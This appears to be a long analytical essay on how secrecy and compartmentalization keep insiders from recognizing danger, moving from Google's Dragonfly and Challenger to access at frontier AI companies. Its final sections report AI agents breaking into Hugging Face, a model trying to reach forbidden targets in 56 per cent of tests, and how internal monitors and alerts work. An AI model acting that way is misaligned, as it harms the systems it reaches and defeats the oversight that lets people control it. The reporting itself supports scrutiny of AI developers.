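In mid-December 2018, Sengupta told the team in a confidential message that Google had no plans to launch and would assign them to other projects. Google had already moved several groups of engineers to projects focused on countries such as India and Brazil. Two of The Intercept's sources said the dispute over 265.com had effectively ended the work, and two said the leaks and the backlash seemed to have forced executives to shelve the plan. A Google spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny the 265.com account, according to MeriTalk.

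Sengupta's message, which The Intercept (2019) published, suggests another explanation. He wrote that managers had already told staff in July, before the leak, that they could not make much progress for the time being. Google needed permission from Beijing, and the trade war between the United States and China had slowed the talks. Dragonfly might therefore have stalled even if nobody had objected. But that same month the head of search told engineers to have it ready to deploy quickly, and managers were aiming for a launch between January and April 2019. They seem to have been waiting for an opportunity rather than giving up. Sengupta was also writing to a team that had just been through months of bad publicity, so he had reason to prefer an account that left out the leak and the protests.

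Political pressure grew through the autumn, after six senators from both parties had demanded answers in August. *Leaked Transcript of Private Meeting Contradicts Google's Official Story on China* (Gallagher, 2018) reports that in early October Vice President Mike Pence called on Google to "immediately end development" of the app. On 11 December Pichai told a House committee that there were no plans to launch "right now". He testified within days of Sengupta's message, so the timing doesn't help much to separate the effect of Congress from that of the privacy team.

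The leak probably mattered most, because the other pressures depended on it. Without it, the privacy team would not have known about 265.com, the 1,400 employees would have had nothing to sign, and Pence would not have denounced the project. Beaumont reportedly feared that the leak had ruined the chance of an early launch. The loss of the 265.com data is the best-documented obstacle to the engineers' daily work, though the evidence for its importance comes from two anonymous people. Google's leaders could have overruled the privacy team or asked it to approve a safer way of collecting the queries, but they were less likely to try either while staff were protesting and Congress was asking questions.

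Employees who wanted to be sure the work had ended still had to investigate for themselves. A group who had never worked on Dragonfly monitored the code for its two apps and counted about 500 changes in December 2018 and more than 400 over the next two months. They also found about 100 people still assigned to its budget, and suspected that development was continuing. But people who knew the project said the engineers might just have been finishing their tasks, and the group could not tell from the number of changes which was true.

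In March 2019 Google said that nobody was working on such a project any more. By then it had also changed how it assessed Dragonfly's engineers for promotion. Google employees normally grade one another's work, but The Intercept reports that a closed committee of managers who had been briefed on Dragonfly graded these engineers instead. Two employees thought executives wanted to avoid more scrutiny. The change may also have protected the engineers from being graded by colleagues who hated the project. In July a Google vice-president told a Senate hearing that the company had "terminated" Dragonfly. According to BuzzFeed News, nobody at Google had used that word in public before, though the company said that nothing had changed.

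## Why partial knowledge misleads individuals and groups

The number of changes to Dragonfly's code told Google's employees little, because it fitted a live project and a dying one about equally well. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why a fact like this is so little help. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

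Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 5 per cent chance of danger means odds of 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the project is dangerous divided by the probability of seeing it if the project is harmless. If the evidence is equally likely in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the evidence does not change the odds.

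Much of what people see on a secret project is about as likely if the project is safe as if it is dangerous, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The meter needles at Oak Ridge would have moved the same way whatever the uranium was for, and a good cover story explains the daily work as well as the truth does. A worker can collect facts like these for years and have no more reason to suspect danger than on her first day.

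### Five teams with one warning sign each

Suppose a project has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous and five teams work on separate parts of it. Each team notices one warning sign, such as an odd order for materials, that is twice as likely if the project is dangerous as if it is safe. Each sign therefore doubles the odds of danger.

| Warning signs known | Odds of danger | Chance of danger |
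|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One | 2 to 19 | 9.5% |
| Two | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| Three | 8 to 19 | 30% |
| Four | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| Five | 32 to 19 | 63% |

If people object only when they think danger is more likely than not, no team will object based on its own evidence. Even four teams that pooled their evidence would fall just below that threshold. All five teams together have enough evidence to justify an objection, but nobody objects because each team reasons correctly from only its own share.

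The five teams need to pool their evidence, because if they only voted, all five would vote to carry on. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each would vote guilty, having two facts against the suspect and one in his favour. If they shared everything they knew, they would have three facts in his favour and two against.

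A 50 per cent threshold for objecting is high if the danger is serious. Someone who would refuse to take a 9 per cent chance of helping to kill thousands of people could object because of her own team's warning sign alone. But about nine in ten of the projects she objected to on this basis would be harmless. It would make more sense for her to ask questions at 9 per cent and object only if the answers were bad, though need-to-know rules make this hard.

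The table's figures also hold only if the signs are independent. Among dangerous projects, and likewise among harmless ones, one team's finding a sign must not make another team more likely to find one. If all five signs come from one rumour that reached the teams by different routes, they count as one sign, and the chance of danger is 9.5 per cent rather than 63. If they overlap only partly, so that each sign after the first multiplies the odds by 1.2, the chance is about 18 per cent. People are poor at discounting repetition, according to *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*. Secrecy makes this harder, since a worker who hears the same worry from two colleagues may not be able to ask where they heard it.

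Facts can also be more informative together than separately. Imagine that half of all dangerous projects buy two particular chemicals and the other half buy neither. Of harmless projects, 45 per cent buy only the first, 45 per cent only the second, 5 per cent both and 5 per cent neither. A clerk who orders the first chemical learns nothing about whether the project is dangerous, because half of the projects of either kind buy it. But dangerous projects are ten times as likely as harmless ones to buy both, so if 5 per cent of all projects are dangerous, someone who sees both orders should raise the chance of danger from 5 to 34 per cent. The Manhattan Project's managers split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers to prevent this kind of inference.

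Pooling information can also reassure people. Suppose each team has a 60 per cent chance of noticing a warning sign if the project is dangerous and a 30 per cent chance if it is harmless, and only two of the five teams have noticed one. Someone who hears only from those two will estimate a 17 per cent chance that the project is dangerous. If she also learns that the other three looked and found nothing, she should lower her estimate to just under 4 per cent. Managers who are confident that a project is safe therefore have a reason to let the teams talk to each other.

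### How much silence is worth

People often reason that if something were badly wrong, they would have heard about it. In an open workplace this reasoning can be sound. Suppose a worker would have a 90 per cent chance of hearing a warning if there were a real danger, and a 10 per cent chance of hearing a false alarm if there were none. If she hears nothing, she should lower her estimate of the danger from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent.

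On a project with strict compartments, an insider who puts the chance of danger at 5 per cent might have only a 2 per cent chance of hearing about the danger if it is real, and a 1 per cent chance of hearing a false alarm if it is not. Silence is then almost equally likely either way, so her estimate should stay at about 5 per cent. The Justice Department's silence about the President's Surveillance Program was weak evidence for the same reason, since hardly any of its lawyers knew about the programme. If an insider knows that managers are withholding facts, she should not treat their silence as evidence.

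Secrecy should alarm an insider only if the organization keeps dangerous projects secret more often than harmless ones. The Army applied its secrecy rules to nearly everything in the Manhattan Project, so a worker could infer little from them about whether the work in her own building was dangerous. Such rules were unusual at Google, so the restrictions on Dragonfly, its project to build a censored search engine for China, were a warning sign, though a weak one because the company also had commercial reasons for discretion.

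### Groups that can talk but don't pool what they know

The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that people who are free to talk will tell each other what they know. Psychologists have been testing this since the 1980s, with discouraging results. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked students at Miami University to choose a student body president from three invented candidates. They read descriptions of each candidate, privately stated a preference and then met in groups of four to agree on a choice. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while his rivals each had four good and four bad. The rest of the information was neutral.

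In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read about all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, and no two members read about the same two. These groups still had the full description between them, and the researchers had warned everyone that other members might have information they lacked. Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83 per cent chose A, compared with 18 per cent of the 38 groups with divided information.

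Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. The facts that support the best choice are scattered among people whose own information favours a different one. Discussion did not correct the students' first impressions and sometimes strengthened them. In the groups where members' own information favoured candidate B, his support rose from 61 per cent before the discussion to 75 per cent afterwards. Seven groups with divided information chose candidate A, but each had started with at least two members who preferred him.

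Stasser and Titus explained this partly by chance. If each of four members has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact known to all four has a 76 per cent chance of coming up, compared with 30 per cent for a fact known to only one. People also tend to argue for the choice they already prefer, so they recall and mention the facts that support it. After the discussions, students with divided information remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had already read about. They did not remember significantly more of his bad points, which they could have learned from each other.

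Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012. According to the summary in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021), groups made better decisions when they shared more of the facts that only some members knew (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect match). Decision quality correlated more weakly, at 0.25, with how much groups focused their discussion on those facts.

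People may still reach the wrong conclusion after seeing all the facts. In an experiment in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, people first read misleading partial information and then a written discussion containing all the facts. Most still missed the right answer because they gave more credit to facts that fitted their first preference. The order of discussion also matters. In one set of groups that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40 per cent found the best candidate when members exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7 per cent when preferences came first. A manager who opens a safety meeting by asking whether everyone is happy to proceed probably makes it harder for the group to notice a danger.

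Other groups have done much better than the 1985 students. Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024), in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, gave groups up to 15 minutes to choose a new university teacher, and 23 of 44 found the right candidate. But they told participants that there was a single most suitable candidate and that every attribute counted equally, whereas people deciding whether a weapons project should continue get no such instructions.

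It is hard to say how far these results apply to workplaces, where colleagues have months rather than minutes, can write things down, and often know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale found that groups containing people who knew each other were better than groups of strangers at identifying a suspect when each member held different clues. An ordinary office should therefore do better than a laboratory group, but strict compartments would remove much of this advantage by keeping the teams strangers.

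The candidates in the 1985 experiment had only mild faults, because the researchers left out extremely undesirable traits to keep the descriptions realistic. A group might be quick to mention one alarming fact, so the experiments are more relevant to a danger that shows up only as several small oddities, none of them worth interrupting a meeting for. Groups facing that kind of danger probably do fail to pool what their members know, though perhaps not at the rates found in the experiments. The students also had nothing to fear from speaking, whereas an engineer may have been told that she will lose her job if she talks.

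### Choosing not to know

Some people avoid finding out how their work affects others, even when they could. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments in which participants made choices that affected other people and could easily find out how, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. Forty per cent avoided the information, and altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower than when the experimenters provided the information.

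The researchers found evidence that people avoid information partly to have an excuse for selfish choices while still thinking well of themselves. Some of the 40 per cent may have been in a hurry or not curious, and most participants chose to look at the information.

In a secret project with a need-to-know rule, an employee who would rather not learn what her work is for can tell herself that it would be wrong to ask. But she may also stay silent because she fears dismissal or sincerely believes that secrecy protects her country, and an observer could not tell these motives apart. The laboratory figure is therefore a poor guide to how common wilful ignorance is in such a workplace. More people might avoid the facts when asking is risky, or fewer when the harm is much greater than a stranger losing a small payment. Still, the experiments give reason to doubt that everyone would use a right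 to ask questions, so managers who want staff to know about a danger should tell them rather than wait for them to ask.

### Structural secrecy

NASA had elaborate rules for sharing information, yet a fatal danger went unrecognized there for years. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The engineers who made its booster rockets had warned the night before that cold could stop the rubber seals from containing hot gas. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that they advised against launching below 53°F. The temperature at lift-off was 36°F.

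The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), traced the decisions about the boosters back to 1977. She uses "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's structure, and its relations with regulators, "impedes knowledge and understanding of activities in the workplace". As an organization grows, people in one part can no longer see what people in other parts are doing. Distance and rank separate them, and specialists use words that outsiders don't follow. Even rules for sharing information can backfire because they produce more paper than anyone reads, and the summaries busy managers rely on leave things out.

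NASA had tried to guard against this. Before each launch, engineers circulated their risk assessments and presented them to people outside their group whose job was to find flaws. NASA also had internal and external safety panels. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers had more to review than they could handle. They relied on the booster group for information and could challenge only what it presented.

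The booster group misjudged the danger rather than hiding it. The boosters came back undamaged from most flights. When there was damage, the engineers found a local cause, fixed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The damage built up gradually and seemed random, so each incident looked like a separate problem. People outside the group might have noticed the trend, but they mostly saw the group's conclusion that the design was safe enough to fly. Vaughan found that managers had broken no rules, although they were accused after the accident of doing so to conceal the problem.

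On the night before the Challenger launch, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the cold by telephone. The contractor's engineers in Utah recommended against flying. The Utah group then left the line to talk privately, and its managers reversed the recommendation. When the call resumed, nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at those sites had expected the launch to be stopped. Some participants had information that might have changed the outcome but kept quiet out of deference to authority or because they thought others were better informed.

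This last meeting is an imperfect example of danger that nobody meant to hide. Columbia Magazine writes that NASA pressured the contractor's managers, and Vaughan herself says that harsh questioning from NASA intimidated the contractor's engineers and managers. The contractor's managers also knew that their engineers had disagreed and could have told the others. The years before the launch are better evidence for her theory, because the reviewers repeatedly approved the boosters though nobody deceived them.

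*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* reports that Vaughan found the same problem behind the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after foam from its fuel tank struck a wing. She wrote most of the relevant chapter of the official accident report, so it adds a second case without independently confirming her analysis. Still, the Challenger evidence alone suggests that ending need-to-know rules would not be enough to make a large project understandable to its staff. Somebody would still have to connect the separate incidents and have the time and expertise to question the specialists' conclusions.

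### When ignorance excuses

Philosophers broadly agree that innocent ignorance of the facts is an excuse, as Alvarez and Littlejohn note in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*. In their example, you are not to blame for putting arsenic in the tea if you didn't know that somebody had put it in the sugar.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things a person may need to be aware of before others can blame her: what she is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives open to her. An operator at Oak Ridge knew that she was adjusting a needle but not that she was enriching uranium, so she lacked the first kind of awareness. Some philosophers think people are responsible only for the particular kind of harm they foresaw, while others think it is enough to have believed that somebody would or might get hurt.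 An operator who guessed that she was helping to make some kind of weapon might be responsible on the second view but not on the first.

Philosophers disagree more about people who know the facts but misjudge their moral significance. A Soviet biologist might have known he was making a weapon from a deadly disease and believed this was right because the Americans had cheated first. Some philosophers would blame him only if he believed his work was wrong overall. Others would blame him because he knew it could kill great numbers of people, which is what made it wrong. His case is complicated because his moral view rested partly on a false claim about the Americans that he had little chance to check.

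Ignorance is usually no excuse if it is the person's own fault. The philosopher Holly Smith uses the term "benighting act" for an act or omission that leaves someone unaware that what she does later is wrong. The directors of the furniture factory would commit one if they cancelled a soil test for fear of the result, then sold the land without knowing it was poisoned. So would an engineer who threw away a hazard report unread.

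It is harder to say when somebody is to blame for the benighting act itself. *Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) sets out two rival answers. Volitionists hold that we are to blame for our ignorance only if we were aware we had to inform ourselves better. Attributionists hold that we are to blame whenever our ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern.

Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy defend versions of the volitionist argument. It starts from the claim that people can't choose their beliefs at will, so they can be to blame for a false belief only if they are to blame for an earlier act or omission that led to it. But they are to blame for that act or omission only if they were aware it was wrong. If they weren't, blame must trace back to a still earlier one, and so on until it reaches one they knew was wrong. People may rarely do wrong knowingly, in which case many of those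 we ordinarily blame have an excuse.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as awareness. Some, including Zimmerman, require a conscious belief at the time of acting. Critics reply that this seems absurd, because people could then escape blame by not thinking about whether their work was wrong. These critics would also count beliefs that a person holds but doesn't have in mind at that moment. The dispute matters for wilful ignorance because someone who has trained herself not to wonder about her work may never consciously think that she ought to ask.

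The directors are to blame on both views if they knew they ought to test the soil, since they broke a duty they were aware of and showed little concern for the buyers. Volitionists and attributionists can disagree about Ken Alibek, who joined the Soviet programme without pressing his doubts about the recruiter's story. A volitionist would ask whether it had occurred to him that he ought to find out more before accepting. An attributionist could blame him for not caring, though his later unease and attempt to leave suggest he was not indifferent for long.

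Workers who keep quiet out of fear don't necessarily lack moral concern. An engineer may worry about the harm but not ask because she might lose her job. On the volitionist view, she may be more to blame than a colleague who never wondered, because she knows she ought to find out. It seems odd to blame the more conscientious of the two, though a volitionist could reply that she had no duty to ask when asking was so risky.

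A worker who puts the chance of danger at 9.5 per cent believes that the project might do serious harm, so she is not simply ignorant. Her suspicion may not oblige her to resign, but it gives her a reason to ask a question if she can do so safely. If her team cannot learn what the other four have noticed, both views would probably excuse all five teams for carrying on. The officials who separated the teams may have no such excuse, particularly if they knew that nobody else could put the warning signs together.

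## Who sees what inside frontier AI companies

An engineer at a frontier AI company may use its newest model every day, whereas nobody at Oak Ridge could try out an atomic bomb. Such access would count against one part of a common worry about these companies, that few employees see the most capable models. The other part, that few see the results of tests on those models, could still be true. An insider might also want to know how the company trained the model, what has gone wrong with it and what customers do with it.

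Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. There is less on Google DeepMind, which is Google's AI division, and on Elon Musk's xAI.

| What an employee might see | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest model | In use inside the company; no headcount found | In heavy use inside the company; no headcount found | Not found | Company logs staff use (2025); no headcount found |
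| Full test results | A safety group gets them; other staff may request a summary | The public gets a risk report; staff access not found | Not found | Not found |
| Training methods | Limited by project, though many staff could read much of the code | Limited to those who needed to know (2023) | Not found | Not found |
| Incident reports | The most serious alerts go to safety, security and research teams | Not found | Not found | Not found |
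| Customers' uses | Automated checks; staff access not found | Not found | Some staff say classified uses would be hidden from them | Not found |

Meta would have "not found" in every row. This doesn't mean that nothing exists, and Meta and Google DeepMind in particular may well have published something relevant.

### The strongest models

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that mentioned Model 2, which it had no plans to release and which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5, previously the company's top model. Staff used both models "heavily" for coding, generating data and agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task with little supervision, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Two months earlier, *A Fable about the future of power*, in the AI newsletter Transformer, described Anthropic's researchers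 as automating much of their work with Mythos, which the public could not use at the time, and a less powerful related model called Fable.

OpenAI's staff also have models that the public doesn't. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the company revealed in September that an unreleased model, more powerful than its flagship Astra, had produced a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

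The claim that few employees see the strongest model is probably false at Anthropic and unproven at OpenAI. Coding is a large part of what technical staff at these companies do, so if Anthropic's engineers were writing much of their code with Model 2, it is hard to see how only a handful of them could have had access. Heavy use alone does not establish wide access, though. Fifty engineers who each ran hundreds of agents would also be using a model heavily, and a few people could have produced the mathematical proof.

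Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but for research and testing they also keep "helpful-only" versions that lack this training. An engineer who has used only the ordinary version may underestimate what the model could help an attacker do, because that version refuses dangerous requests.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the Chinese developer Zhipu AI said it gave staff time-limited access to helpful-only models, and only for a legitimate research need. xAI did not select that safeguard. The only one it reported for broad internal use was logging all staff inputs and model outputs and keeping the logs for at least 30 days. OpenAI referred the institute to its published safety policy. These are the companies' own descriptions from mid-2025, and their practices may have changed since.

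### Did OpenAI restrict people or activities?

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety policy. A model at that level could, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists new controls on the company's own work with such models, including isolated test environments, limits on the networks and tools a model can reach, stronger protection for the weights, and more monitoring. OpenAI also paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet the new standard.

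All of these were limits on activities or on the model itself. OpenAI did not announce that only certain employees or teams could use Astra. It came closest to a limit on people on 18 August, when *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentioned reducing "standing privileges", access rights that an account holds permanently, even when its owner doesn't need them. This was one item in a list of changes to the company's computing systems, and OpenAI did not say how many people it affected.

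In practice, restricting activities can also restrict people. A researcher whose experiment is on hold cannot use Astra for it, even if she is still on the access list. On 18 August a significant number of training and testing jobs were still on hold.

Restricting activities probably helped insiders who wanted to judge the model. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment work (making a model behave as its developers intend) to the new systems first, so people studying Astra's dangers could resume before some of the colleagues trying to make it more capable. A manager applying an ordinary need-to-know rule might instead have given access only to the developers. OpenAI had also told the public about the danger within a day of reaching its conclusion, so the restrictions did not hide it.

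By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and had restarted a large training run it had been holding back. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also said that only a small group of testers would at first get the model's most advanced cyber abilities. This restriction applied to customers rather than staff.

The US government had imposed a clearer restriction on people in June, when it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, inside and outside the country, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to NDTV's *Trump Tightens Grip On AI, Asks OpenAI To Limit GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic responded by shutting off access to both models worldwide. It isn't clear whether the order covered the company's own foreign employees. If it did, engineers on the same team could have had different access depending on their nationality.

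### Using a model and reading its test results

After OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI tested whether its models would cheat in a similar way. It gave each model extremely hard or impossible tasks in a simulated environment and put tempting targets within reach. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get at those targets in 56 per cent of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while its successor, Astra, never tried.

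An engineer who used Sol to tidy up code would have had little chance of discovering this. Her tasks could be completed, her copy of the model had its safeguards, and nobody had left a target beside her work. She could easily have concluded that the model behaved well, which would have been true of everything she had seen. In this case she could read the result because OpenAI published it in *Path to Astra*.

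The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes how the company handles results it doesn't publish. Before deploying a covered model, OpenAI tests it and compiles the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leaders appoint for a year at a time. The group recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a delegate decides, with or without the group's advice. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The rules also cover an agentic system that OpenAI uses only internally, if it is a substantial advance on earlier ones.

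Other employees may "request and receive a summary of the testing results" and of the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. This gives employees more access than anything in General Groves's rules, because they do not have to show that their work depends on the information.

But she has to know there is something to ask about. She can read the system card for a released model, so the right to a summary is most useful for unreleased models, which she is least likely to have heard of. The exception for sensitive information could also exclude a lot. OpenAI has an obvious reason not to circulate a working method of attack, but the more dangerous a model is, the more of its results might qualify as sensitive. No figures were found for how many employees have asked for a summary or how many requests OpenAI has refused.

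In May 2026 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* confirmed that the company was still using the Preparedness Framework. In August OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework, so the right to a summary may be changed or removed.

Sometimes the people with full access don't know much either. Anthropic wrote in its August report that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. Axios took this as a sign that Anthropic finds its own models' abilities and risks hard to understand. An employee who read every result could be almost as uncertain as a colleague who read only the summary. This resembles the case of the furniture factory's untested soil, except that Anthropic did run tests, which had become too easy.

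Staff may also start using a model before anybody has finished testing it. In the Future of Life Institute survey, xAI reported having no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment. Zhipu had requirements, but they were less strict than those for public release. At least one company reported that outside safety tests had finished only after broad internal deployment. At such a company, hundreds of employees could be using the strongest model before a full set of test results existed for any of them to read.

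Stix and her colleagues had this gap in mind when they proposed a system card before internal deployment. OpenAI has since moved some way towards treating internal use as a stage with its own risks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists internal deployment as a separate stage between research and public release, with alignment testing and close monitoring of the model's behaviour as safeguards. Testing before internal use at least produces results that someone could share.

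The gap may soon matter more. Later that month, *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, relayed an Axios investigation based on accounts from more than two dozen people who knew about internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees said that some unreleased models were more capable than anything on the market and harder to control in tests. The options under discussion included keeping future frontier models inside the companies and halting the training of more advanced ones, though neither company had adopted either as a general policy.

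Some employees knew enough about these models to be alarmed. The interviews can't show how many, because reporters seek out well-informed employees. But if companies kept their best models internal, staff would lose the public system card, which is probably the easiest place for many of them to read about test results.

### Training methods and "information tenting"

Companies have openly compartmentalized their training methods because a rival could use them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described his company's approach in Patel's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a 2023 podcast interview. Anthropic had found more efficient ways to train models, which it called compute multipliers because each was equivalent to having more computing power. It told people about a particular multiplier only if they needed to know, so very few people could leak all the secrets, though more could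 leak one. Amodei compared this to the methods of intelligence services and resistance cells, and said that if everyone in a thousand-person company knew every secret, "I guarantee you have a leaker", and a spy as well.

Anthropic had introduced these measures only months before, when it had about 150 employees. It is much larger now, and how it applies the rule today is unclear.

Not knowing about efficiency tricks can make it harder for a researcher to judge danger, because these tricks affect how soon more dangerous models arrive. If a company has found four improvements, each equivalent to having 1.5 times as much computing power, and their effects multiply, together they are equivalent to about five times as much. A researcher who knows of only one might expect the next model to be a modest advance and think she has plenty of time to raise her concerns. Chicago's scientists had a similar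 problem when the rules kept them from learning the timetable at Los Alamos. Unlike them, the AI researcher can probably see from the models that progress is faster than she expected.

OpenAI went further and restricted whole projects. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported on a system called information tenting, which lets only people who have been read in on a project use its code and data or discuss it. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), OpenAI applied it to key projects such as o1, a model it developed in 2024.

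Accounts differ slightly on who could discuss o1. McKay writes in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that only employees cleared for the project could talk about it in communal parts of the office. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, only colleagues with access could discuss the project with those working on it. Under either version, an engineer without access was not supposed to ask a member of the team over lunch what o1 could do.

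Some staff found this hard to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. The same person said OpenAI later refined the system so that more employees could learn about the parts they needed without getting access to everything else.

That refinement presumably made the work easier to do, but it could also make it harder to judge. Someone who has "everything" can see how the parts of a project fit together. To use invented numbers, suppose OpenAI had first given 50 people access to all five parts of a project, then changed the rules so that 300 people knew one or two parts each and only 20 knew all five. Many more employees would know something about the project, but fewer could connect warning signs from all five parts. OpenAI may instead have given more people partial access without taking full access from anyone.

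The stated reason for the rules was security. McKay writes that they began in the summer of 2024 and became much stricter after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI believed had been trained on answers from OpenAI's models. The Decoder reports that OpenAI described the changes as part of a broader investment in security rather than a response to one incident. Neither explanation suggests that managers were trying to keep safety concerns from spreading, as Yonatan Zunger suspected was happening at Google, but the rules could still have had that effect.

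Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, described information at the company as tightly compartmentalized, with separate workspaces and layers of permissions in the messaging service Slack, according to Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos*.

A Reuters investigation from November 2026 makes OpenAI sound much more open. In The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, five people familiar with the company's practices complained that its security was too weak. They said OpenAI stored most of its code in one place, where anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work separately under strict access controls, and that the shared store did not contain model weights or critical details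 of its models.

Both accounts can be true. OpenAI may have very tightly restricted access to a few projects and left most of the others open to anyone who could read the code. It is also easier to forbid employees from discussing a project than to reorganize a company's entire codebase to limit access, so an employee might have been unable to ask a colleague about a project but able to read much of its code.

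In principle, an engineer with the right access could learn a lot from the shared code. It was dense and complicated, but Reuters points out that AI agents can now sift through that much material. Ruth Huddleston had no such help in working out what the letters on her calutron meant. The engineer could ask an agent to collect scattered facts about a project from hundreds of files, which is the kind of pooling that compartments are supposed to prevent.

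In practice, an employee who is worried about a project might hesitate to search widely for information about it. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A court filing alleges that he also used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. After that case, the worried employee's searches could look very much like spying.

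Her access may not last, either. In August a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto improving the security infrastructure, one person told Reuters, and the company was planning another round of security work. As at Los Alamos, openness at OpenAI and Anthropic exists mainly to help the work. Both companies have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, according to Reuters, partly because it attracts staff and helps produce breakthroughs.

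### Reports of what has gone wrong

Employees who use a model every day can fail to notice that it occasionally misbehaves. Suppose it does something alarming once in every 10,000 tasks, at random, and a thousand employees each give it 2,000 tasks in a month. There will be about 200 alarming events, but each employee has only an 18 per cent chance of seeing one. About 820 employees will see nothing wrong, and most of the others will see a single event that they could take for a fluke. Someone who reads all the incident reports will know the model has a problem, but hardly any of the users will unless they tell each other what they have seen.

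OpenAI said in August 2026 that automated monitors check what its most capable models do during training and testing, and that it aims for an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Before that summer, the monitoring did not cover every training run in which a model used tools, so some misbehaviour may have gone unrecorded.

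Several teams therefore hear about the worst events very quickly. It is less clear who reads about them afterwards, or whether an engineer on another team can look up how many alerts there have been. xAI's logs of internal use would let somebody reconstruct an incident, but the company could keep these logs without anyone reading them or sharing what they contain.

A few outsiders may soon see more than most employees do. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, with access to selected unreleased models, training data, test results, and behaviour that the monitors have flagged.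 One claim Apollo will check is that models have not tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use.

Apollo's freedom to publish is more limited. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. An OpenAI engineer who relies on the published reports could therefore learn that something is missing, but not what it is.

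In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and thezvi argues that these terms fall short of that. He seems right, since OpenAI is giving the assessors only some of the resources its researchers use. But the pledge is vague because employees' own access varies so much. An engineer who isn't in any tent may well see fewer training records and flagged incidents than Apollo's team will.

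### What customers do with the model

Most employees presumably can't read customers' conversations, and few customers would want them to. OpenAI uses automated classifiers, among other methods, to detect customers who try to use its models for cyberattacks. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's monitoring systems for Astra also take in more context when they check high-risk users. Staff who work on misuse may therefore learn a good deal about how people abuse the model, even if their colleagues don't.

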